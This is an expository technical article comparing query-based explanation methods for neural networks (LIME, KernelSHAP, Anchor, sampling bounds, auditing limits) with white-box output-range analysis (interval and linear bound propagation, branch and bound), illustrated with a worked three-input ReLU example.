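# Combining query-based explanations with output-range analysis of neural networks

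## Questioning a network from outside and bounding it from inside

A neural network is a function whose many numerical parameters, called weights, are fitted to data during training. Networks classify images, detect malicious software and help lenders decide on credit, but it is not clear from the weights why a particular input led to a particular decision. Explanation methods are designed to supply that reason after training. A query-based explanation uses only the network's outputs on chosen inputs, so computing it does not require the weights. Range analysis uses the weights to compute lower and upper bounds on the output over a whole set of inputs. The two methods are complementary because a few queries can suggest an explanation or expose a wrong one, while bounds can establish whether an explanation holds without exception.

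Even highly accurate networks need explanations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a data set of pneumonia patients on which neural networks predicted bad outcomes much better than older methods. Patients with asthma died less often in those data, but only because doctors knew they were at higher risk and treated them faster. A network that learned this pattern would rate asthmatics as safe, and this would look correct when tested on more data from the same hospitals.

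### What the classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a class. Most work on range analysis deals with ReLU networks, which alternate between two operations. An affine step computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative result with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A final affine step produces one score per class, and the network returns the class with the highest score.

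A neuron is active when the input to its ReLU is not negative. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network's output is an affine function of its input. The whole function is therefore continuous and piecewise affine, as Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) note in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*. The inputs that activate the same neurons form a polyhedron, within which the output changes at a constant rate in each feature. This makes exact analysis possible but computationally intensive, because n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive.

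A network with three inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to follow by hand. Its features x1, x2 and x3 each lie between 0 and 1, and its score is

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2 + x3 − 0.5) − 0.25.

The decision is "accept" if f is above 0 and "reject" otherwise. Feature x1 feeds only the neuron that raises the score, x3 feeds only the neuron that lowers it, and x2 feeds both.

The case to explain is the input (1, 1, 0). The first neuron receives 1 + 1 = 2 and passes on 2. The second receives 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and passes on 0.5. The score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, so the decision is "accept".

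How firm a decision is depends on its margin, which is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other class. The decision stays the same as long as the margin is positive. A network with a single score fits this definition if "reject" has a constant score of 0, which gives the accepted case a margin of 1.25.

### Who can see what

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to a system. Black-box access lets a person send the system inputs of their own design and study the outputs. White-box access opens the full system, including the weights, the activations of inner neurons and the gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input). Grey-box access, between the two, gives limited internal information. For the small network above, a person with black-box access can send (1,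 1, 0) and get an answer back, while a person with white-box access has the formula.

Black-box methods work on any type of model, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that their results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, because they come from the system's own behaviour. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum that an auditor should have. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, recommend such methods when the network is out of reach, for example in a remote audit of a learning service. However, a black-box explainer works with an approximation of the network and can miss information that the weights would have given. In many security products, the network and the explainer run in the same system, so the weights are available.

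However, several popular white-box explainers use the weights without proving anything about inputs other than the one being explained. Integrated gradients, for instance, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input to the given one, so inputs off that line don't affect the result. Range analysis uses the weights to bound the network's output over a whole set of inputs.

Outsiders can often only query a model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, found that third-party evaluations of the most advanced AI models had mostly gone through external interfaces. OpenAI has since announced that four outside assessors will examine its internal models, but according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), their access is limited and differs between assessors. An auditor would not need a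 copy of the weights to run a range analysis. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor runs arbitrary computations on the model while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Network size is a separate obstacle. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) handle image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, which are large for this field but far smaller than a commercial language model.

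### What an explanation of one decision states

Some explanations describe a whole model. Camburu gives the example of a decision tree trained to imitate a network, but warns that a simple model can hardly capture all the irregularities of a complicated one. Most methods explain one decision at a time, but even these explanations are statements about other inputs. For example, saying that x1 was responsible for the acceptance of (1, 1, 0) implies something about what happens when x1, or everything except x1, takes other values.

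The perturbation region is the set of inputs over which an explanation is claimed to hold. A common choice is every input in which each feature is within a fixed amount ε of its given value. For images, each pixel may then become slightly lighter or darker. With only three features between 0 and 1, it is feasible to use the whole cube of possible inputs. An explanation that holds for a small ε may fail for a larger one, so the claim needs to specify its region.

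A **sufficient set** is a set of features that, when held at their present values, keep the decision the same whatever values the other features take within the perturbation region. In the example, {x1, x2} is sufficient over the cube if the network accepts (1, 1, x3) for every x3 between 0 and 1. The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so methods look for a set from which no feature can be dropped. One decision can have several such sets. The literature also uses a weaker notion with almost the same name. Under Camburu's definition, a subset suffices if the model makes the same prediction once the information from all other features is removed. In practice, this means replacing those features with a neutral value, such as a black patch in an image, which tests only a single input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) requires the same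 decision for every value the other features can take in the region, and this is the form of sufficiency that range analysis can prove.

An **attribution** gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. LIME, a widely used black-box method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the given input and uses the model's coefficients as the attributions. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each feature its average contribution over all orders in which features can be revealed. They add up to the difference between the network's output on the given input and its output on a neutral baseline.

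Camburu shows how Shapley values differ from sufficient sets with a toy program that rates film reviews. It returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither (a further rule for "very good" does not matter here). A review containing both words scores 0.7. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it is revealed first and 0.1 if it is revealed after "good", so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. The only minimal sufficient subset is "nice" alone. It leaves out "good" because the program did not need that word to reach this score, whereas the Shapley value credits "good" for the score it would have produced without "nice". Both answers describe the program correctly, so a disagreement between two explainers does not necessarily mean that either is wrong.

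A **counterfactual** is an input with a different decision, usually one as close as possible to the given input. For the accepted case, it would be a rejected input close to (1, 1, 0). Counterfactuals suit people who want to know what would have to change, such as rejected applicants. Checking that the decision is different takes one query, but checking that no closer counterfactual exists is much harder, because that claim concerns every input within that distance. Casper and colleagues warn that many counterfactual explanations made with black-box methods are misleading, because they do not reliably identify which features cause the output to change.

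A **rule** states a condition and a decision, for example "if x1 is at least 0.8 and x3 is at most 0.2, accept". It can start from one case, but it applies to every input that meets the condition, so a user can apply it to other cases. Anchor, a black-box method, searches for rules that hold for nearly all inputs it samples. Precision measures this as the share of inputs matching an explanation, under a stated distribution, that get the same decision.

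### What samples show and what bounds show

Precision and sufficiency are different claims about an explanation. Precision is a proportion that depends on the distribution of inputs, whereas sufficiency allows no exceptions in the perturbation region. A single counterexample, meaning an input in that region that agrees with the explanation but gets a different decision, refutes sufficiency even if no real user would ever submit that input. A rule with counterexamples can still have 100 per cent precision if the distribution never draws from the part of the region where they lie.

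More queries narrow this gap without closing it. Casper and colleagues state that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. For any finite list of queries, a second network exists that gives the same outputs on all of them but a different decision somewhere in between, so an outside observer cannot tell which of the two is running. A limit on how fast the score can change would rule out some of these alternative networks, but someone would first have to establish that limit, most obviously from the weights.

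The gap is wide in practice. Bassan and colleagues ran Anchor on 100 images from each of three data sets and checked whether the features it returned were sufficient within a fixed distance of the image. They were sufficient for 25 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, 3 per cent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and 17 per cent of the traffic signs in GTSRB. Anchor is designed for high precision under its own sampling, not for covering every input, so a reader who takes its output for a guarantee will usually be wrong. Producing a guarantee takes much longer, however. Anchor needed about half a second per digit, while Bassan and colleagues' own method, which uses proofs, needed two minutes. For traffic signs the times were 0.14 seconds and almost three hours.

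Range analysis can give such a guarantee because it covers all inputs in the region together. Dutta and colleagues define the task as finding an interval that contains every output the network can produce on a given set of inputs, and that exceeds the true range by no more than a chosen tolerance at either end. If the interval for the margin has a positive lower end while the features in a candidate set stay fixed, no input in the region can change the decision, so the set is sufficient.

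A lower end at or below zero is inconclusive, because the margin may really drop that far or the bounds may be loose. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network over a region, can therefore return three answers: proved, refuted by a concrete input, or unknown. It is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved, and complete if it never returns "unknown" when given enough time. For ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids a running time that can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. De Palma and colleagues note that verifiers for large models routinely stop at a time limit and so give up completeness in practice. Another option is to accept wider bounds to reduce computing time. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, replace the network with a smaller one whose weights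 are intervals. The resulting range is safe but less precise, and their experiments show the trade-off between precision and computing time.

Most combined methods divide the work accordingly. A query takes one forward pass, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. Range analysis takes far more computation, so it makes sense to save it for claims that have survived the queries. The algorithm of Dutta and colleagues already works in a similar way. To find the highest output over a region, it starts from one input and climbs along the gradient until it stops improving. It then uses an exact solver to check whether any input in the region scores higher by more than the tolerance. If the solver finds one, the gradient search resumes from there. If the solver shows that none exists, the highest value found so far plus the tolerance is a proven upper bound. The climbing steps need gradients,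 which black-box access doesn't provide, but each step yields a concrete input and its output, as a query does.

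## What sampled queries can establish about a decision

LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchor explain a decision by randomly changing the input, querying the network on the changed versions and summarising the outputs as attributions (LIME and KernelSHAP) or a rule (Anchor). All three results depend on the distribution from which the changed inputs are drawn, so any stated guarantee must specify that distribution.

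### Fitting a linear model to the outputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which starts by describing the input as a row of on/off switches that a person can understand. In a text, each switch might stand for the presence of one word. LIME draws random combinations of switches z′, turns each back into an ordinary input z and queries the network for f(z). Each sample gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the explained input x and σ is a chosen width, so nearby samples count for more. LIME then looks for the linear function g that minimises

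Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

over the samples while using at most K features. An exact search for the best K features would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 samples, a laptop needed under three seconds to explain a prediction made by 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

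In the three-input example, one way to switch a feature off is to move it to 0.5, the middle of its range. LIME can then query all eight combinations of features on and off. With all three features off, the score is 0.25. Switching on x1 (from 0.5 to 1) or x3 (from 0.5 to 0) adds 0.5 in every combination. Switching on x2 changes nothing, because its effects on the two neurons cancel. LIME therefore returns 0.5 for x1, 0 for x2 and 0.5 for x3, and its linear model fits all eight outputs exactly. In terms of the original features, that model is g = x1 − x3 + 0.25.

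The perfect fit does not extend to the whole cube. At (0, 0, 0), g is 0.25, which means "accept", but the network's score is −0.25. The second neuron is inactive there, so x2 no longer cancels out, and raising x2 to 1 would change the decision to "accept". The second neuron was active in all eight queries, and the network accepted them all, although it rejects 7/24 of the cube (about 29 per cent).

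LIME guarantees a good weighted fit to the samples it drew. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g matches the network on those samples and showing users the result, but in this example that check would show no error. They also consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, demonstrates that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty, so a single set of coefficients can look more certain than it is.

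KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression to compute Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call the weights in LIME heuristic and derive a different formula for them. For M features, of which k are switched on, the weight is

π(z′) = (M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k)),

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces g to match the network exactly in those two cases. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression over all 2ᴹ combinations, known as coalitions, returns exactly the Shapley values. In the example, the six other coalitions each have weight 1/3, and KernelSHAP gives the same 0.5, 0 and 0.5 as LIME.

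With 30 features there are more than a billion coalitions, so KernelSHAP must sample them. The proof applies to the sum over all coalitions and does not bound the error of a sampled estimate, though later work has measured and bounded that error. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) writes the objective as an expected squared error over coalitions drawn with probability proportional to π. The regression is therefore accurate on average over artificial on/off patterns, which are not a sample of the inputs the network receives in use.

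The explanation also depends on the values assigned to absent features. Lundberg and Lee define a coalition's score as the network's expected output given the features that are present. To make this easier to compute, they allow treating the features as independent and replacing each absent feature with its average, though this replacement is correct only for a linear model. The example above replaced absent features with their averages. If KernelSHAP instead averages the score over all values of the absent features between 0 and 1, the attribution for x2 rises from 0 to about 0.07 and that for x3 falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. A model can also behave differently on an explainer's artificial samples than on real inputs.

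### Growing a rule until it passes a test

An attribution does not specify which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, addressed this with rules made of conditions that the explained input x meets. The precision of a rule A is

prec(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0], with z drawn from D(z | A).

Here D is the distribution of changed inputs, and D(z | A) is the same distribution restricted to inputs that satisfy the rule. Anchor can only estimate this average from samples, so it asks for a rule that meets a precision threshold τ with high confidence:

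P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The experiments used τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. In its simplest form, the search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make a list of candidates, each of which adds one condition to the current rule.
3. Estimate which candidate has the highest precision. An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate and spends its queries on the current leader and its strongest rival. It stops once the top of the rival's interval is no more than a tolerance ε above the bottom of the leader's.
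4. Keep sampling the winner until its interval lies entirely above or entirely below τ. If it lies above, return the rule. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The full version keeps ten candidates at a time and returns the passing rule with the greatest coverage, which is the share of inputs from D that the rule applies to. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules, describes how a general rule usually loses coverage and gains precision as the search makes it more specific.

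For the accepted input (1, 1, 0), let each condition hold one feature at its present value and let D draw the others uniformly between 0 and 1. The empty rule has a precision of 17/24, or about 71 per cent. Holding x2 = 1 raises this only to about 72 per cent, while holding x1 = 1 raises it to 100 per cent. Holding x3 = 0 gives 96.875 per cent, because the network then rejects only when x1 + x2 is at most 0.25, a triangle of area 0.25²/2 = 0.03125.

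Both x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 pass the 95 per cent threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.1, which is larger than the difference between the two precisions, so Anchor can pick either rule in step 3. If it picks x3 = 0, the rule meets Anchor's precision requirement, but the network rejects (0, 0, 0), which satisfies the rule. The set {x3} is therefore not sufficient.

Anchor's precision also means different things for different types of data. For tables, Anchor keeps the features in the rule and copies the rest from a real row of the data set, as its forerunner did in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). For text, it replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech. For images, it pastes another picture over everything outside the rule, which Ribeiro and colleagues admit is quite unrealistic. A precision of 95 per cent on these composites is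 therefore weak evidence of how precise the rule is on ordinary photographs.

### How much a clean run of samples proves

If a share p of the inputs matching a rule get a different decision, the probability that n independent samples include none of these failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the rule x3 = 0, p is 0.03125, so this probability is about 73 per cent for ten samples and about 4 per cent for a hundred.

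The same formula gives a bound when p is unknown. If the failure rate were p or higher, a clean run of n samples would have a probability of at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p shows that, after a clean run, one can state with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean samples is roughly 3/n. It takes 59 clean samples to support a precision of at least 95 per cent, 299 for 99 per cent and 2,995 for 99.9 per cent. At this confidence level, the procedure gives a false bound at most 5 per cent of the time. For instance, a hundred clean samples would put the failure rate of x3 = 0 below 2.95 per cent. The true rate is higher, but a hundred samples would all be clean only 4 per cent of the time.

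The bound assumes that someone fixed the rule before drawing the samples. Testing m rules and keeping one with no observed violations requires replacing δ with δ/m. For 1,000 rules, this requires about 3.3 times as many samples.

A good rule will often show a few failures, and the question is then whether its precision still exceeds the threshold. If the true precision were only τ, the probability of observing a share of μ or more in n samples would be at most exp(−n · kl(μ, τ)), where

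kl(μ, τ) = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

For μ = 0.96875 and τ = 0.95, this is about 0.0042, so it takes around 700 samples to reduce the probability to 5 per cent. The forerunner of Anchor used Hoeffding's bound, which does not account for the fact that averages near 100 per cent vary less. It would require about 4,260 samples.

Recent experiments suggest that certification in practice takes a few times the theoretical number of queries. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) certified success rates for 220 claims about components inside networks, using between 32 and 45,329 queries per claim. The median number of queries was 3.0 times ln(1/α)/kl(μ, τ), where α is the permitted error probability. At that ratio, certifying 95 per cent precision for the rule x3 = 0 would take about 2,100 queries. A rule whose precision is further above the threshold needs far fewer.

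Tests based on sampled queries are weakest at detecting rare failures. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes sampling versions of LIME and Anchor that estimate precision from a limited number of samples, such as 500, and warns that they can miss counterexamples between the samples. If 0.1 per cent of the matching inputs fail, 500 samples will miss all of the failures about 61 per cent of the time.

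Knowing a rule's exact precision does not remove the ambiguity left by a finite list of queries. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, for any labels on finitely many randomly drawn inputs, some classifier fits those labels and still gives the rule exactly that precision. The result applies when the precision is below 100 per cent and the classifier could be a decision tree of any size. The proof uses a contrived classifier with a tiny box around each input that contradicts the rule. Together, the boxes are small enough to stay within the share of inputs on which the rule can fail at that precision.

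### Where sampling works well

A rule with exceptions can still help people predict what a model will do. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict the decisions of several models on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". On income data, 55 per cent of the predictions were correct without an explanation, 68 per cent after one LIME explanation and 100 per cent after one Anchor rule. For questions about two images, 93 and 99 per cent of the predictions were correct with Anchor, against 58 and 76 per cent with LIME.

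The students also made fewer predictions with Anchor, apparently because the rule made it clear when it did not apply. On the income data, they answered 43 per cent of cases after an Anchor explanation and 89 per cent after a LIME explanation. But LIME did as well as Anchor on the reoffending data after one explanation, and slightly better on the income data after two (90 against 87 per cent). The study was small and involved only students, but it supports the idea that high precision is useful to people even without a proof.

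Sampling needs only a model's outputs, not its parameters. Ribeiro and colleagues applied Anchor to boosted decision trees, neural networks and a translation system without changing the basic method. They also used LIME to examine a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on words unrelated to either topic, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class.

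Samples can also follow the real data. If a lender draws applications that match a rule from its own records, the rule's precision estimates how often it will hold for similar applicants. Such a sample can be better evidence about typical cases than a proof, which treats rare and common inputs alike.

### Short explanations with a guarantee

Anchor tests the precision of its rules, but it does not guarantee that they are short. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, give an algorithm that guarantees both, using only queries. They work with d binary features and the uniform distribution. A set C of features is an ε-error certificate for x if it satisfies

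Pr[f(y) ≠ f(x) | y agrees with x on C] ≤ ε,

where y is a uniformly random input. With ε = 0, this is a sufficient set over all possible inputs. A query-only method may have to try every combination of the free features to confirm that case, which for 30 features means more than a billion queries. Allowing some error can also make the explanation much shorter. Blanc and colleagues note that a single feature may be enough for a 1 per cent error rate when only the full set of features gives zero error.

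They prove that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of all inputs, the algorithm returns an ε-error certificate whose size is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the model's average certificate complexity. Average certificate complexity is the size of the smallest error-free certificate for an input, averaged over all inputs. The returned certificate's size does not depend on d, but the number of queries is polynomial in d and the same three quantities.

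The algorithm differs from Anchor mainly in how it chooses the next feature. Suppose the output depends only on whether two features, xi and xj, are equal. Fixing either one alone leaves the precision at 50 per cent, as does fixing an irrelevant feature. A search guided by precision may therefore add all d − 2 irrelevant features before xi or xj.

Blanc and colleagues instead measure noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each feature has a small chance of receiving a new random value. With a 10 per cent chance per feature, the output in this example changes 9.5 per cent of the time. Fixing xi or xj reduces this to 5 per cent, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it unchanged. The algorithm adds the feature that reduces noise sensitivity the most, repeats this with that feature fixed, and then checks the precision of the resulting set with a number of samples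 proportional to log(1/δ)/ε².

Queries alone can find short, precise explanations, even though several proofs show that finding the shortest one is intractable. This is possible because the algorithm may fail on a few inputs, and because its certificates are compared with the model's average rather than with the best certificate for each input. Blanc and colleagues name the restriction to binary features and the uniform distribution as the main limitation. Income and age are neither binary nor uniformly distributed, so the theorem does not cover a typical credit model.

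### Regions in which an explanation remains accurate

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, take an existing explanation and ask how far from the original input it still applies. For a linear explanation g, they define fidelity at an input as 1 − |f − g|. They look for the largest w for which fidelity stays above a threshold θ at every input whose features each lie within w of their original values.

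Their algorithm, Ecertify, tests one region at a time with up to Q queries. If it finds no violation, it tries a larger region, and if it finds one, it tries a smaller region. The simplest version samples uniformly, while the most elaborate one concentrates its queries near the points where fidelity was lowest. For uniform sampling, the probability that the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true minimum f* is at least

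1 − exp(−Q · F(f* + ε)),

where F(v) is the share of the region with fidelity at or below v. This is the bound for clean samples again, with F in place of the failure rate.

For example, LIME's linear model for the three-input network, g = x1 − x3 + 0.25, is exact where x2 + x3 is at least 0.5, and its error elsewhere is 0.5 − x2 − x3. With θ = 0.75, the permitted error is 0.25. In a box of half-width w around (1, 1, 0), restricted to the cube, the error stays within this limit up to w = 0.75. At w = 0.8, the error exceeds the limit in only about 0.2 per cent of the region, so a check using 1,000 uniform queries would wrongly approve the region about 14 per cent of the time.

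F depends on the unknown minimum, f*. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F from the sampled fidelities, using either the lowest value found or θ in place of f*. The resulting probability is also an estimate, and it is least reliable when the samples have missed a small area of poor fidelity. In a synthetic test with ten features, the correct half-width was 0.1. With 10,000 queries per region, two of the three sampling strategies returned 0.1 on average, but the third overestimated it at 0.117.

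Knowing how fast the model can change would remove some of this uncertainty. If the model's output changes by at most l per unit of distance, and the explanation g, with coefficient vector α, matches the model at x, then g is accurate to within an error t everywhere within distance t/(‖α‖ + l) of x. This part of the region needs no queries if l is already known.

### Auditing explanations that someone else provides

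So far, the person checking an explanation could choose the queries, but applicants who compare the decisions and explanations they received from a company cannot. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who sees only a random sample of inputs and the model's decisions and explanations for them. Such checks matter because the company controls both the model and the explainer, and may have a reason to make its decisions look fair.

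Here, an explanation consists of a region R around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model inside R. An explanation is bad if the classifier and the model disagree on at least a share γ of the real data in R. The auditor must estimate what share of explanations is bad. The key quantity is the locality λ, the smallest share of the data that falls into any explanation's region. To check an explanation, the auditor needs to see other inputs from its region. When λ is one in a million, finding one in the smallest region takes about a million inputs on average.

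The lower bound makes this precise. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances that define an accurate estimate. For every auditor, there are a model and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third unless the number of inputs exceeds

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the required amount of data is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ. The theorem assumes tolerances below 1/48, γ below 1/3, a λ smaller than the square of one of the tolerances, and data that are not concentrated on single points. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditor that succeeds with a number of inputs proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not depend on λ. Auditing is thus feasible when explanations cover large regions, as Anchor rules for small tables can.

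In high dimensions, the regions where local explanations are accurate may have to be tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation within a ball either misclassifies at least one sixth of the data in that ball or covers at most a share 3^(1 − d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion. The example is artificial, but they expect explanations of real images to be similarly local.

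These are worst-case results, and other audits may need fewer queries. *XAudit* (2022) studies how explanations can reduce the number of queries needed to audit a model, and finds large average reductions in experiments despite pessimistic worst cases. An auditor who can choose the queries could also sample directly inside R and apply the bound for clean samples, which does not involve λ. However, this would measure agreement on artificial inputs, because real data from such a small region remain just as scarce. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an effective auditor needs more access to the model, possibly including its parameters.

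## Computing the range of a network's outputs from its weights

Sampling leaves a question about the three-input network open: does x1 = 1 secure acceptance by itself? The network never rejects a sample with x1 = 1, but that is not a proof. The weights turn the question into a calculation. With x1 fixed at 1, the score is

f = ReLU(1 + x2) − ReLU(x2 + x3 − 0.5) − 0.25,

and {x1} is a sufficient set if f stays above 0 for all x2 and x3 between 0 and 1. The lowest value of f is in fact 0.25. Range analysis has to establish this, or at least some positive lower bound, without trying every input.

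### Intervals

Interval bound propagation follows the network's ordinary computation but carries a lower and an upper bound in place of each number. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, give the rules. If the inputs to an affine layer Wx + b lie between the vectors l and u, its outputs lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ contains the negative ones, and both have zeros elsewhere. The bounds swap places for negative weights because a negative weight makes the output smallest when its input is largest. ReLU never decreases, so it can be applied to both ends separately: [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

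In the example, the first neuron receives 1 + x2, which lies between 1 and 2, and outputs it unchanged. The second neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its output lies between 0 and 1.5. The score is therefore at least 1 − 1.5 − 0.25 = −0.75 and at most 2 − 0 − 0.25 = 1.75. These bounds are correct, but because the lower bound is negative, they don't show whether the score is always positive.

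Each neuron's interval is exact on its own, but combining the two introduces an error. A score of −0.75 would require x2 = 0 in the first neuron and x2 = 1 in the second, but both neurons receive the same x2. Interval arithmetic keeps only the endpoints of each interval, not the inputs that produced them. This is called the dependency problem.

Cutting the region into smaller boxes reduces the error. If x2 may vary only within a slice of width w, the interval lower bound for that slice is 0.25 − w, so slices of width 1/8 are narrow enough to prove that x1 = 1 is sufficient. This works with two free features but is impractical with many, because halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

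### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the inputs by bounding the score with a linear function of them. Its best-known forms are CROWN and DeepPoly, which LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat as the same analysis. Affine layers need no approximation. A ReLU whose input z lies between l and u needs none either if l is at least 0, when it passes z on, or if u is at most 0, when it returns 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and the method encloses it between two lines:

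αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line.

The method then works backwards from the score. To find a lower bound, it replaces each unstable ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. When it reaches an affine layer Wx + b with coefficients A, it replaces A with AW and adds Ab to the constant. At the input, this leaves a single linear function, which is minimized over a box by setting each feature to its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and to its highest value if the coefficient is negative.

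In the example, the first neuron is always active and contributes exactly 1 + x2. The second is unstable, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, and has a negative coefficient in the score. Its upper line is 0.75(z + 0.5), which equals 0.75(x2 + x3). Substituting gives

f ≥ 1 + x2 − 0.75(x2 + x3) − 0.25 = 0.75 + 0.25x2 − 0.75x3.

The bound reaches its minimum of exactly 0 at x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. This is much better than −0.75 because the two effects of x2 now largely cancel. But acceptance requires a score above 0, so the question is still undecided.

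Standard CROWN chooses the slope α by a rule of thumb, whereas α-CROWN searches for the best one with gradient steps. In the example, the upper bound on the score is 1.75 − 0.5α, so setting α = 1 lowers it to 1.25, the true maximum. Changing α cannot raise the lower bound above 0, because that bound depends only on the upper line of the second neuron, which does not contain α.

A narrower interval between l and u also improves the result, because it brings the two lines closer together. Luna, a tool by LeCates and Wu, therefore starts with a pass of interval arithmetic to find the unstable neurons. It then runs backward passes from neurons inside the network to tighten their bounds before bounding the output. Luna is the first C++ implementation of α-CROWN. LeCates and Wu report that, on the benchmarks it supports from the 2025 verification competition, its bounds are at least as tight as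 those of auto_LiRPA, the standard Python library, and its overall running time is lower.

A linear bound also suggests which input to query, namely the one where the bound is lowest. Here that input is (1, 0, 1), and one forward pass gives it a score of 0.25. The network accepts it, so the bound is loose at that point and there is still no counterexample. For the rule x3 = 0, the same method gives f ≥ x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.25. This bound is lowest at (0, 0, 0), which is the known counterexample to that rule.

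### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound settles the undecided cases by dividing them. De Palma and colleagues describe it as a loop over a list of unresolved subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem:

1. Take a subproblem and search for a counterexample. If there is one, the claim is false.
2. Otherwise, compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the subproblem is settled.
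3. If it is not, split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list.
4. When the list is empty, the claim is proved.

In the example, one split is enough. If the second neuron is inactive, it contributes nothing, and f = 0.75 + x2, which is at least 0.75. If it is active, f = 1 + x2 − (x2 + x3 − 0.5) − 0.25 = 1.25 − x3, which is at least 0.25. The output is positive in both cases, so the network accepts every input with x1 = 1, and the set {x1} is sufficient over the whole cube.

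Splitting the range of an input would also have worked. For x3 between 0.5 and 1, the second neuron is always active and the linear bound is 0.25. For x3 between 0 and 0.5, the bound is about 0.42. De Palma and colleagues split on ReLUs because this works better when the input has many features.

Each case also comes with a condition on the inputs, and ignoring it can leave the bounds loose. When the second neuron is inactive, f = 0.75 + x2 and x2 + x3 is at most 0.5. The formula alone gives an upper bound of 1.75, at x2 = 1. The condition makes 0.5 − x2 − x3 nonnegative, so adding β(0.5 − x2 − x3) to the formula still gives a valid upper bound for any positive β. With β = 1, the formula becomes 1.25 − x3, so the score is at most 1.25. β-CROWN adds such terms to linear bound propagation and adjusts the multipliers to tighten the bounds.

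Once every ReLU has been assigned a case, the network is affine on the remaining region, and linear programming can find its exact minimum there. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, provided it enforces the assigned cases as constraints. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so good bounds matter even for an exact search. They reduce the number of unstable neurons at the start and let the search settle some subproblems without splitting them further.

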